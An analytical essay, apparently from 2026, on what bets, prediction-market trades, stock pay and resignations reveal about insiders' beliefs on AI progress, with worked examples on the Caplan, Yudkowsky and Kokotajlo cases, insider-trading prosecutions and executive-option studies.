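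According to Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett paid his $500 at the start. If he could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the money would have grown to about $670 by 2029. Assuming he gets back his own stake along with Caplan's if he wins, he needed a 67% chance of winning to break even, rather than the 50% implied by the odds alone.

Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, an A, on the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on, as Caplan admitted with "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. It then got the highest mark in the class on an exam for a new course, according to Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement, but today's models would almost certainly win the bet for Barnett.

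The terms of a bet can also fail to capture the bettor's belief. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that a crash would happen by the end of 2026, which implies that he thought the probability was above 17%. They defined a crash as meeting two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia earning less than $8.5 billion from data centers in a quarter. Both AI companies soon passed those levels, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that a crash under these terms had become impossible. Remmelt could therefore not have won even if AI shares had lost most of their value that year.

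Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but they staked no money. Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI until early 2021, gave it less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed settling the bet in "epistemic credit". If AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given the event twice the probability. If it didn't, they should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84). Christiano later agreed that people could reasonably adjust their trust by less, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

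In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's olympiad problems under the same exam rules as human contestants (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Yudkowsky seemed to have won, but he and Christiano had never quite agreed on the terms. Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted to count only an AI built before the olympiad, according to his comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Readers disagreed about whether the result was enough. In any case, Christiano, the recent insider, had given the worse forecast. One commenter had expected this in 2022, guessing that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky.

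### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she's right, so the other side has to pay first. Caplan describes such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

For Yudkowsky this is a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, which he has to repay only if the world survives. The belief it implies depends on how cheaply he could have borrowed elsewhere. If that rate is *r*, the loan from Caplan is a better deal only if

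(1 − chance of doom) × $200 < $100 × (1 + *r*)¹³.

| Interest rate elsewhere, after inflation | Chance of doom above which the bet is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

A person who usually borrows on a credit card could take the bet without fearing AI at all. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point in the comments at Econlib (2017), where he called it "really just a loan" apart from the value of putting two prominent people on record. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky's stated motive was partly a joke: Caplan nearly always wins his bets, and Yudkowsky wanted to use that talent to keep the world from being destroyed.

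Caplan reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has since paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500 plus inflation on the same date. Colburn has less time than Yudkowsky before he must pay back double, so he accepted a higher interest rate. Still, $100 or $250 is too little to show much about anyone's fears. Yudkowsky risked more in 2016, when he lost two bets of several thousand dollars each. In one, he bet against the Go program AlphaGo in its match with the champion Lee Sedol.

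Caplan has an even longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, who wins $5,000 if AI has transformed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan made himself the judge of whether that is plausible. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at the company. His household's Anthropic shares must be worth far more than $5,000, so the bet can hardly matter to him financially.

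The main wagers with money at stake compare as follows:

| Who bet on what | Staked, to win | Chance needed, from the odds alone | Link to an AI lab | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brundage: AI can do 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000, to win $2,000 | 91% | Had left OpenAI two months before | Open |
| Barnett: AI gets A's on 5 of 6 exams by January 2029 | $500, to win $500 | 50% | None at the time | No settlement announced |
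| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one milestone before 2026 | Up to $1,000, at even odds | 50% | None at the time | Conceded and paid |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen: 15% growth by the end of 2033 | $60,000, to win $240,000 | 20% | Albanie, Google DeepMind | Open |
| Remmelt: AI market crash by the end of 2026 | $5,000, to win $25,000 | 17% | None | Practically lost |

### Why a refused bet is weak evidence

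Gary Marcus has also challenged Elon Musk to bet on his AI forecasts. In 2022, Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) invited him to bet on this in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, which the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted either offer.

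He could have declined the bet even if he believed his own forecasts. Winning $10 million would mean as much to a person with $500 billion as winning $20 would to a millionaire, and accepting would have given a critic months of publicity. Marcus had also chosen the question, and a sensible person may turn down a bet she expects to win if her opponent drafts the terms, because she could lose a dispute over the wording.

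Suppose 2 in 100 executives who sincerely made a forecast like Musk's would accept an offer like Marcus's, and none who were bluffing would. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Musk was sincere should lower that to 49.5% after he declined. If Musk had accepted, the observer should have become certain that he was sincere. Marcus's offers are also weaker evidence of his own confidence than a bet would have been, because he could expect Musk to ignore them.

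### Trading on company secrets

Prediction markets let people bet without finding an opponent or giving their reasons. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a share in an outcome pays $1 if it happens and nothing otherwise. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, a share in a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion cost about 68 cents in the market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. By the earlier formula, buying made sense only for someone who thought the chance was above 68%. Someone who already knew the valuation would fall in that range could earn about 32 cents a share with no risk.

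OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the trades. Wired called it the first confirmed dismissal of this kind at a large technology company.

Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for possible insider trades. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since March 2023, held in 60 wallets (accounts). In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, bets totaling $309,486 on the correct outcome came from 13 wallets with no previous trades. Two days after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, someone used another new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never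 traded with it again.

These patterns are suspicious, but they don't show who the traders were. Thirteen wallets could belong to one person, who could be a contractor, a business partner or a journalist the company had briefed about the launch, rather than an employee. The risk would usually be foolish for a well-paid employee. If she had a 5% chance of being caught and losing $2 million in unvested shares, the expected cost would be $100,000, several times what the Altman trader made. Analysts also tend to notice unusual bets after they win. After The New York Times raised questions about a trader's successful bets on Senate races, *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider history and found more innocent explanations.

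In the best-documented case at an AI company, which did not concern AI, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. They allege that he used confidential search data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). One of the bets was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year, when most traders gave that almost no chance (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

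If the figures are right, the account made 44 cents for each dollar it risked. A winning bet at odds of 50 to 1 would make $50 per dollar, so most of the money must have gone into bets on outcomes that other traders already thought fairly likely. Spagnuolo could have been completely certain of those outcomes without having any opinion about whether AI will keep improving.

### Rules and prosecutions

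Polymarket has become more hostile to insiders. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said it was "cool" that his market gave people a financial incentive to reveal information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. By May 2026 the company was boasting that its referrals had led to both of the industry's arrests so far. Its main market still operated offshore and sometimes let customers register without identity checks, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, so a careful insider could be hard to find.

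Kalshi, a US-regulated rival exchange, bans insider trading. It fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Employers' rules on prediction-market betting vary. Shortly before the dismissal, OpenAI changed its policy to explicitly ban staff from using its confidential information to bet. But few of the more than 100 companies and firms that Semafor contacted for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) had explicit rules, and Google declined to comment. Apple restricted betting by employees and contractors that November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Some banks go further than OpenAI's ban on using confidential information. According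 to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets sources say*, Bank of America restricts staff from certain bets about companies, the economy and financial services. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that preset trading plans don't help here because they cover sales of a company's shares, not bets about the company.

Whether US insider-trading law covers such bets is still unsettled. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, has brought its own civil case against Spagnuolo. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the criminal charges. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and that the US has no authority over an Italian citizen who lived in Zurich and used a foreign platform (Wired, quoted in Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).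 In October, a Manhattan judge was considering a related question in the case of a former special forces soldier who bet on the removal of Venezuela's president after helping to plan it (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026). The rulings could affect how much outsiders learn from these markets, since insiders who fear prison will trade less.

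### Hidden trades and public bets

A hidden trade is a cue, since the trader would prefer that nobody noticed it. Brundage and MacAskill wanted people to see their bets, so they stood to gain attention as well as their winnings. By that standard, the trades from the 13 new wallets are better evidence of sincere belief. But those trades were about a browser launch less than two days away, while Brundage and MacAskill bet on questions that matter far more for judging AI's prospects.

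Insiders have little reason to make hidden trades on those larger questions. Suppose an engineer is certain that AI will pass some milestone within three years, and she can pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. She would earn 11% in total, or about 3.6% a year, which she might get from a safe bond. Several users who discussed the olympiad question complained that long-running markets tie up money they could use elsewhere. If the engineer thinks other investors badly underestimate AI, she can invest far more in chip stocks and sell whenever she likes.

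Hidden trades may also not stay hidden for long. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets about military events. Gillison (2026) reported in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* that other traders had been copying these wallets. If people start watching markets on AI launches as closely, an insider could mislead a rival by opening a new wallet and betting a few thousand dollars on the wrong date. Outsiders could not distinguish that trade from a leak until the launch.

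## Pay packages, and what people give up by leaving

Most people who bet on AI risk only a small part of their wealth, but a job at an AI company can determine most of what a person owns. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and Meta reportedly offered a few researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each. These packages mostly show how much employers will pay for scarce skills. They are weaker evidence of what employees believe, because few employees could choose between stock and cash.

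Leaving a company can reveal more about a person's beliefs than accepting its pay. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked about 85% of his family's wealth to stay free to criticize it. His choice is strong evidence that he distrusted the company, but only indirect evidence that he expected more computing power to keep producing better AI.

### What each side of a pay deal reveals

An employer that offers an engineer $2 million a year presumably thinks she will add at least that much value, or that losing her to a rival would cost at least that much. Like capital spending, the offer uses shareholders' money, and managers have their own reasons to want a famous team.

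An engineer who accepts an AI company's offer shows only that she prefers the whole package to her next best offer. Suppose the company offers her $300,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock each year, and a bank offers her $700,000 in cash. She should join the AI company if she values the stock at more than $400,000 a year, or about 27 cents per dollar of its official value. She could think that investors had paid three times what the shares were worth and still accept.

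Her choice would reveal much more if the company let her swap the stock for cash and she declined.

### Why a share is worth less to an employee than to the market

In 2002 the economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy published a way to measure what stock options are worth to the executives who receive them, based on how much guaranteed cash would leave an executive equally well off. That amount is usually well below the options' market value, because the executive can't sell them and already depends heavily on one company, while an outside investor can spread her money over thousands.

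The same method works for shares. Suppose a company gives an employee $1 million of shares that will either double or halve before she can sell them. The market price is right on average if the chance of doubling is one in three, and the employee agrees with those odds. With a risk aversion of 3, as in earlier examples, the shares are worth this much to her:

| What she already owns | Value to her of $1 million in shares | Chance of doubling at which she would take the shares over $1 million in cash |
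| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million in cash | $970,000 | 36% |
| $4 million in cash | $870,000 | 43% |
| $500,000 in cash | $680,000 | 66% |
| $500,000 in cash and $3 million of the same shares | $530,000 | 93% |

Many experienced employees of AI companies are in roughly the position shown in the last row. One who chose more shares over cash would be showing extraordinary confidence in her employer, but one who took the cash might still put the chance of the shares doubling at twice the market's estimate.

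NBER's *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, a summary of Hall and Murphy's work, reports that the gap between what options cost a company and what they are worth to its executives helps explain why executives demand large premiums to accept options instead of cash.

Taxes, however, can favor stock over cash. With some kinds of option, an employee owes no tax until later and may then pay the lower rate on long-held shares. At the California rates in the tender-offer example, she should prefer stock to cash even if risk made the stock worth only 80 cents on the dollar to her before tax. Choosing stock for that reason would not show any special optimism.

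### Why companies pay in stock anyway

A company seems to waste money when it gives an employee $1 million of shares that the employee values at $530,000. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, working paper 2004, journal version 2005) tests three explanations for why companies do this, using data on option grants to middle managers.

Owning stock gives employees below the top little financial reason to work harder, though that is one explanation for why companies grant it. An engineer with $10 million of shares in an $852 billion company owns about 0.001% of it, so if she works nights and weekends and adds $1 million to its value, she gains about $12. Oyer and Schaefer rejected this explanation for options that companies give to all employees.

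They found that the other two explanations fit the data. Stock pay may attract applicants who expect the company to do well, since they value it more than other applicants do. It may also help keep them. When an industry is booming and rivals raise their offers, an employee's unvested shares usually gain value too, so she has more to lose by leaving just when others most want to hire her.

If stock pay attracts optimists, many employees of an AI company were more hopeful than outsiders before they had any inside knowledge. They may now know more than outsiders, but their willingness to hold the stock also reflects that earlier optimism.

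In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (2007), Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter showed that employees' excessive optimism isn't enough on its own for a company to profit by paying them in stock. Suppose an engineer thinks a share is worth $150 when it trades at $100. She won't give up more than $100 of salary for it, because she can buy one from a broker at that price. The company profits from her optimism only if the market price is itself too high, or if the company can offer her something she prefers to ordinary shares and can't buy elsewhere, such as long-term options. They found that companies made more use of options to pay ordinary staff when those staff were likely to be too optimistic.

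Engineers at a private AI company can't buy its shares through a broker, as they could if it were listed, so the company can sometimes get more for its shares from them than from investors. An engineer who thinks a share is worth $150 might give up $130 of salary for it, even when investors would pay the company only $100. Managers would be glad to pay in shares they privately thought were overpriced, but would prefer to pay in cash, if they had enough, when they thought the shares were far too cheap. Heavy stock pay is therefore poor evidence that a company's managers are confident about it.

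### OpenAI's stock pay

OpenAI told investors that its stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2026) reposted. That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, and more than seven times what Google had disclosed in 2003. TechSpot says the Google comparison is adjusted for inflation, but NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* gives an inflation-adjusted multiple of 4.5.

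The average says nothing about how the stock was divided, and a few very large grants could account for much of it.

OpenAI's stock pay also came to 46.2% of its revenue, against an average of about 6% for the 18 companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The percentage is so high mostly because investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, about 38 times its revenue. Stock pay of $1.5 million each for 4,000 employees comes to $6 billion, which is only 1.2% of the company's value but about 46% of a year's revenue.

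OpenAI has also let new staff earn their stock sooner. Technology companies traditionally make new employees wait a year before any shares vest, a delay known as a cliff. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which adds that xAI had made a similar change that summer. The official reason, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, saw the change as a way to win scarce engineers from other labs.

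The change makes it harder to learn anything from a person's decision to join. With a one-year cliff, an engineer who doubted the company would last a year had reason not to join. Without it, she can work for three months, keep three months' stock and leave.

### Meta's offers

The figures for Meta's 2025 recruiting drive are much larger, but almost all come from press reports or competitors. That June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered $100 million signing bonuses to some OpenAI staff, whom he was trying to keep. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved to Meta, denied receiving such a bonus. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had offers of that size and that these were not simple signing bonuses.

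The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had helped found a start-up, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg. If the report is right, Deitke either valued his start-up and his independence at an amount between those two offers or was bargaining well. Either way, his choice doesn't show how far he expects AI to progress.

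According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, and he declined. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Reaching $1.5 billion would have required top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price, so the offer was worth far less when Meta made it. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, on terms that are not public.

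Meta could have made such offers without expecting superintelligence. It spent about $70 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2025, and Deitke's reported package cost about $63 million a year. If one researcher could make those assets 0.1% more useful, he would be worth the money. The pay offers and the data center spending are best counted as a single piece of evidence of Meta's confidence in AI, because the same people made both decisions and the researchers are valuable largely because the data centers exist.

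### Awards that depend on milestones

Elon Musk's pay awards at Tesla and SpaceX are better documented, because both companies described them in official filings. Tesla's shareholders approved his award in November 2025. It consists of about 424 million shares, or roughly 12% of the company, in twelve equal parts. To earn each part, Musk has to bring Tesla to a new market value and meet one more operating target. SpaceX's prospectus ties his award there to even more distant goals. The filed terms and the reported offers compare as follows:

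| Package | Most it could pay | What triggers payment | Source of the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, Matt Deitke | About $250 million over four years | Not public | Press report |
| Meta, Andrew Tulloch (declined) | $1.5 billion over at least six years | Top bonuses and a large rise in Meta's shares | Press report, which Meta disputed |
| Tesla, Elon Musk | About 424 million shares | Market value from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, plus targets for profit, cars, robots, robotaxis and driving-software subscriptions | Company filing |
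| SpaceX, Elon Musk, main award | A large block of shares with extra votes | Market value up to $7.5 trillion and a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people | Company filing |
| SpaceX, Elon Musk, second award | A smaller block of shares | Higher market values and data centers in space with 100 terawatts of computing capacity | Company filing |

For scale, humanity now uses energy from all sources at a rate of about 20 terawatts.

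Musk loses very little if he misses the targets in such awards, so accepting one doesn't show that he expects to meet them, though commentators sometimes treat it as proof. Someone who puts the chance of earning a $100 billion award at 60% would accept it, and so would someone who puts it at 1%, because neither has to give up anything. Spence's condition therefore fails. If the award required handing over $10 billion of existing shares, only someone who put the chance above about 10% would accept. Even Musk's lock-up at SpaceX was a better signal than the award, because it stopped him from selling shares he already owned.

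Musk also had a reason to want the Tesla award that had little to do with his forecast. He had said he wasn't comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla without enough votes to avoid being ousted, and the award could give him many more votes.

Shareholders didn't have to believe in the targets either. If Tesla reached $8.5 trillion and Musk received the full 12%, the existing shares would still be worth about five times their value at the time of the vote. An investor who thought this very unlikely could still vote for the award, because it would cost her almost nothing if Tesla fell short. She might also fear that Musk would leave if shareholders rejected it.

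The targets show which outcomes the boards consider valuable. Tesla's board chose a million robots and a million robotaxis, so it evidently thinks they would be worth a great deal. Some of the other targets are much easier. For example, Tesla had already delivered about 8 million of the 20 million cars that one target requires. Because targets range from ambitious to almost routine, an outsider has to look at each one before deciding what a board expects.

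### An executive with no shares

Sam Altman's position is the reverse of Musk's. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he confirmed in an interview published in October that he owns no direct equity in OpenAI. He has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Fortune (2026) reports that his salary is about $76,000.

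Altman may still believe in OpenAI's prospects. Running the company gives him a great deal of power and fame, and he told his interviewer that having the most interesting and impactful job in the world mattered more to him than money. He also has large investments elsewhere. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, noted that OpenAI's planned listing would bring closer scrutiny of possible conflicts between those investments and the company. He may therefore gain from OpenAI's success in ways that his shares in it don't reflect.

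Altman now calls his decision not to take equity a mistake, partly because people found it suspicious. The remark is weak evidence of his beliefs because he gave up nothing by making it, and an executive whose company is about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to say he wishes he owned some.

His lack of equity also makes some of his other statements less informative. He said in the same interview that OpenAI would put its mission first even if its share price fell a lot. In September he had ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. He could be sincere about both, but the financial cost of a lower share price or a late listing falls mainly on OpenAI's staff and investors. A founder with $20 billion of shares would bear much of that cost himself.

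### What an employee loses by leaving

Journalists often write that someone who resigned "gave up" equity, which can mean several things. An employee who leaves normally keeps her vested shares and loses the unvested ones, but most of those were pay for work she will no longer do.

Suppose an engineer has $6 million of stock left to earn over three years, or $2 million a year, and resigns for a job that pays $1.5 million a year more in cash than her old salary. She gives up $500,000 a year, although a journalist could write that she walked away from $6 million. If she valued her stock at only about half its market price, as the employee in the last row of the first table does, she would consider herself about $500,000 a year better off. She may also come out ahead if a rival gives her new shares to replace the old ones.

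To work out what a resignation cost, an outsider therefore needs to know what had vested, what was about to vest and what the person did next.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI for about two years and resigned in April 2024, saying that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked him, like other departing staff, to sign an agreement never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which most employers never take back. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times later reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's wealth.

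Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms in May. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and apologized for the clause. The company then released former staff from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

He ended up losing nothing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. If he thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would take the shares, and he had a risk aversion of 3, the risk was as bad for him as a certain loss of 57% of his wealth, or about $1.1 million. But if he could also count on future earnings worth twice his current wealth, the risk was only as bad as losing about $260,000.

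Even the lower figure is a lot to pay for the right to criticize a former employer. Someone who thought OpenAI was behaving well would have had no use for that right, and someone who only disliked his manager would probably have signed. Kokotajlo also chose before the terms became a scandal, so he had little reason to expect fame. Few acts by any AI insider do better on the tests of who pays and how large the stake is.

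His refusal to sign most clearly shows that he believed OpenAI might do something dangerous enough to need public criticism. He would have had less reason to believe this if he had expected AI to stall. In 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The scenario is much more direct evidence of his views on progress than his refusal to sign.

Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that resignations had decimated the group working on the safety of human-level AI. It lists eight others who left, besides Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of its computing power, according to Lawfare, but Leike said it had struggled to get enough. Little is known about what these people gave up. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who is also on the list, went to Anthropic,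 which builds the same kind of AI, so their departures aren't evidence that they expected progress to slow.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew even more attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been there for four months and needed to stay for six before any stock vested. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years, which presumably includes his time at OpenAI, his previous employer.

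The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $8 million over four years (an invented figure), he would have received the first $1 million after six months, in November. By leaving in September, he would have lost the roughly $670,000 of it that was for the four months he had already worked. The other $7 million would have required three and a half more years of work after November.

Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering people who suspected that warnings about powerful AI were a form of advertising, and his sacrifice is convincing evidence that his weren't. It also suggests that he thought the warnings were urgent, since he could have waited two months and said the same things. It doesn't rule out a wish for attention, because the post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views, and some people would give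 up $670,000 for that much attention.

He still owns OpenAI stock. If his warnings led governments to slow AI development, he would probably lose money on it, which makes the warnings slightly more credible. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that pressure from competitors would eventually force it to cut corners.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is harder to assess. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should operate as carefully as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied by pointing to tighter security and more outside testing (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

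The three cases compare as follows:

| Person | Time at the company | Equity at stake | What he is known to have lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About two years, OpenAI | About $1.7 million, already vested | Nothing, after OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Jacob Coxon | Four months, Anthropic | First shares due in two months | All his Anthropic stock, of undisclosed value |
| David Robinson | Three and a half years, OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

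If Robinson joined with an ordinary four-year grant, about seven-eighths of it had vested when he left. He could keep that stock and still criticize OpenAI in public because of the change that followed Kokotajlo's refusal. The same essay would have cost him much more in April 2024, before that change.

凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on the essay, quotes online commenters who said that anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. Disclosure would be useful, and it could sometimes make a resignation more credible. Quitting is weaker evidence of someone's beliefs if they have sold all their stock and can afford to leave, but a person who still owns $10 million of shares is warning the public against their own financial interest.

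Robinson's apparent change of mind may be better evidence than anything he gave up. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as an outsider to Silicon Valley who joined in 2023 sceptical of both enthusiasts and doomsayers. After three years inside, he could no longer dismiss the arguments about catastrophe. Many people who join safety teams are worried about AI from the start, so their worry when they leave reveals little about what they saw there.

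### Why others stay

Resignations are a poor guide to how many insiders think AI is dangerous. When Coxon said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger kept his job. They seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried researcher can do more good inside the company or outside it.

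Staying also pays much better than leaving, so it is weaker evidence of what someone believes. A person who secretly thought the risk was negligible would stay too. But Hubinger publicly agreed with a critic of his employer, which could have hurt him professionally, and his agreement makes Coxon's account more credible than the resignation alone does.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to danger. Dina reports that Altman attributed a series of executive exits in 2026 to OpenAI's fast growth. Some people are dismissed. 凤凰网 mentions three safety researchers whose departure from OpenAI became public the day before Robinson's essay. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

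Researchers can reduce the influence of any one person's motives by studying large numbers of departures. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* (Ashwini Agrawal, Isaac Hacamo and Zhongchen Hu, 2021) used online CVs to track when ordinary employees joined and left listed US companies. These movements helped predict whether a company's shares would do unusually well or badly. Accounting data and surveys suggested that the employees knew something about future profits that investors had not fully noticed.

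Like the earlier studies of employees' option exercises and share purchases, this one concerns a company's profits and share price. Many engineers leave an AI lab because a rival has offered them more money, so heavy departures could be bad news for that lab even while AI as a whole was booming. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still has her career and most of her future wealth in AI. If many engineers left for lower-paid jobs at banks and hospitals, that would be much better evidence that they expected AI progress to slow.

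## Where capital spending and personal choices have diverged

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend nearly three times as much on long-lived assets in 2026 as they did in 2024. Over that period, insiders at several AI companies sold billions of dollars of shares and bought almost none. These trends conflict less than they seem to. Some of the largest sales grew in dollars only because share prices rose, and Jeff Bezos sold far fewer Amazon shares in 2025 than in 2024, while the company's spending rose by about two-thirds. The divergence is clearest at Nvidia, where one director sold much more stock in 2026 while the company's biggest customers spent record amounts.

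### Executives who hold on to their options

Economists have often compared how chief executives handle their own stock options with how their companies invest. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, introduced the most common method in a study of 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. A cautious executive with most of his wealth in one company should exercise his stock options and sell the shares well before the options expire. They called a chief executive overconfident if he kept more risk than that, and they measured it in three ways:

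- Late exercise. At least twice, he held on to options through their fifth year although the shares were worth over 67% more than the option price. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 and two-thirds of his wealth in the company would have exercised some by then. Of the 113 chief executives who had the chance, 58 did this.
- Holding to the end. He kept an option until its final year, usually the tenth. Of 661 chief executives, 85 did.
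- Net buying. Over his first five years in the data, he bought shares in more years than he sold. Of 158 chief executives, 97 did, and the study then looked only at what their companies invested in later years.

On all three measures, these executives' companies invested more when they had more cash. Under a late exerciser, each extra dollar of cash flow went with about 23 cents more investment than under other chief executives. Malmendier and Tate also sorted companies by how much they relied on selling new shares to raise money. Holding to the end made a clear difference only in the most reliant fifth, where it went with about 50 cents more investment per extra dollar of cash flow.

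This is not the same as finding that optimists always invest more. In the study's model, a chief executive who overestimates returns by a fraction Δ wants to keep investing until

(1 + Δ) × (actual return on the last dollar) = 1.

Suppose that spending *I* billion dollars on data centers brings in 20√*I* billion. A realistic chief executive stops at $100 billion, where one more dollar would bring in exactly one dollar. One who overestimates returns by 20% wants to spend $144 billion. The extra $44 billion brings in $40 billion, so shareholders lose $4 billion. But if the company has just $110 billion of cash and borrowing capacity, he has to sell new shares to pay for the rest. He thinks investors undervalue those shares, so he stops short of $144 billion. Every extra dollar of cash then lets him build more, whereas the realist spends $100 billion with or without the extra cash.

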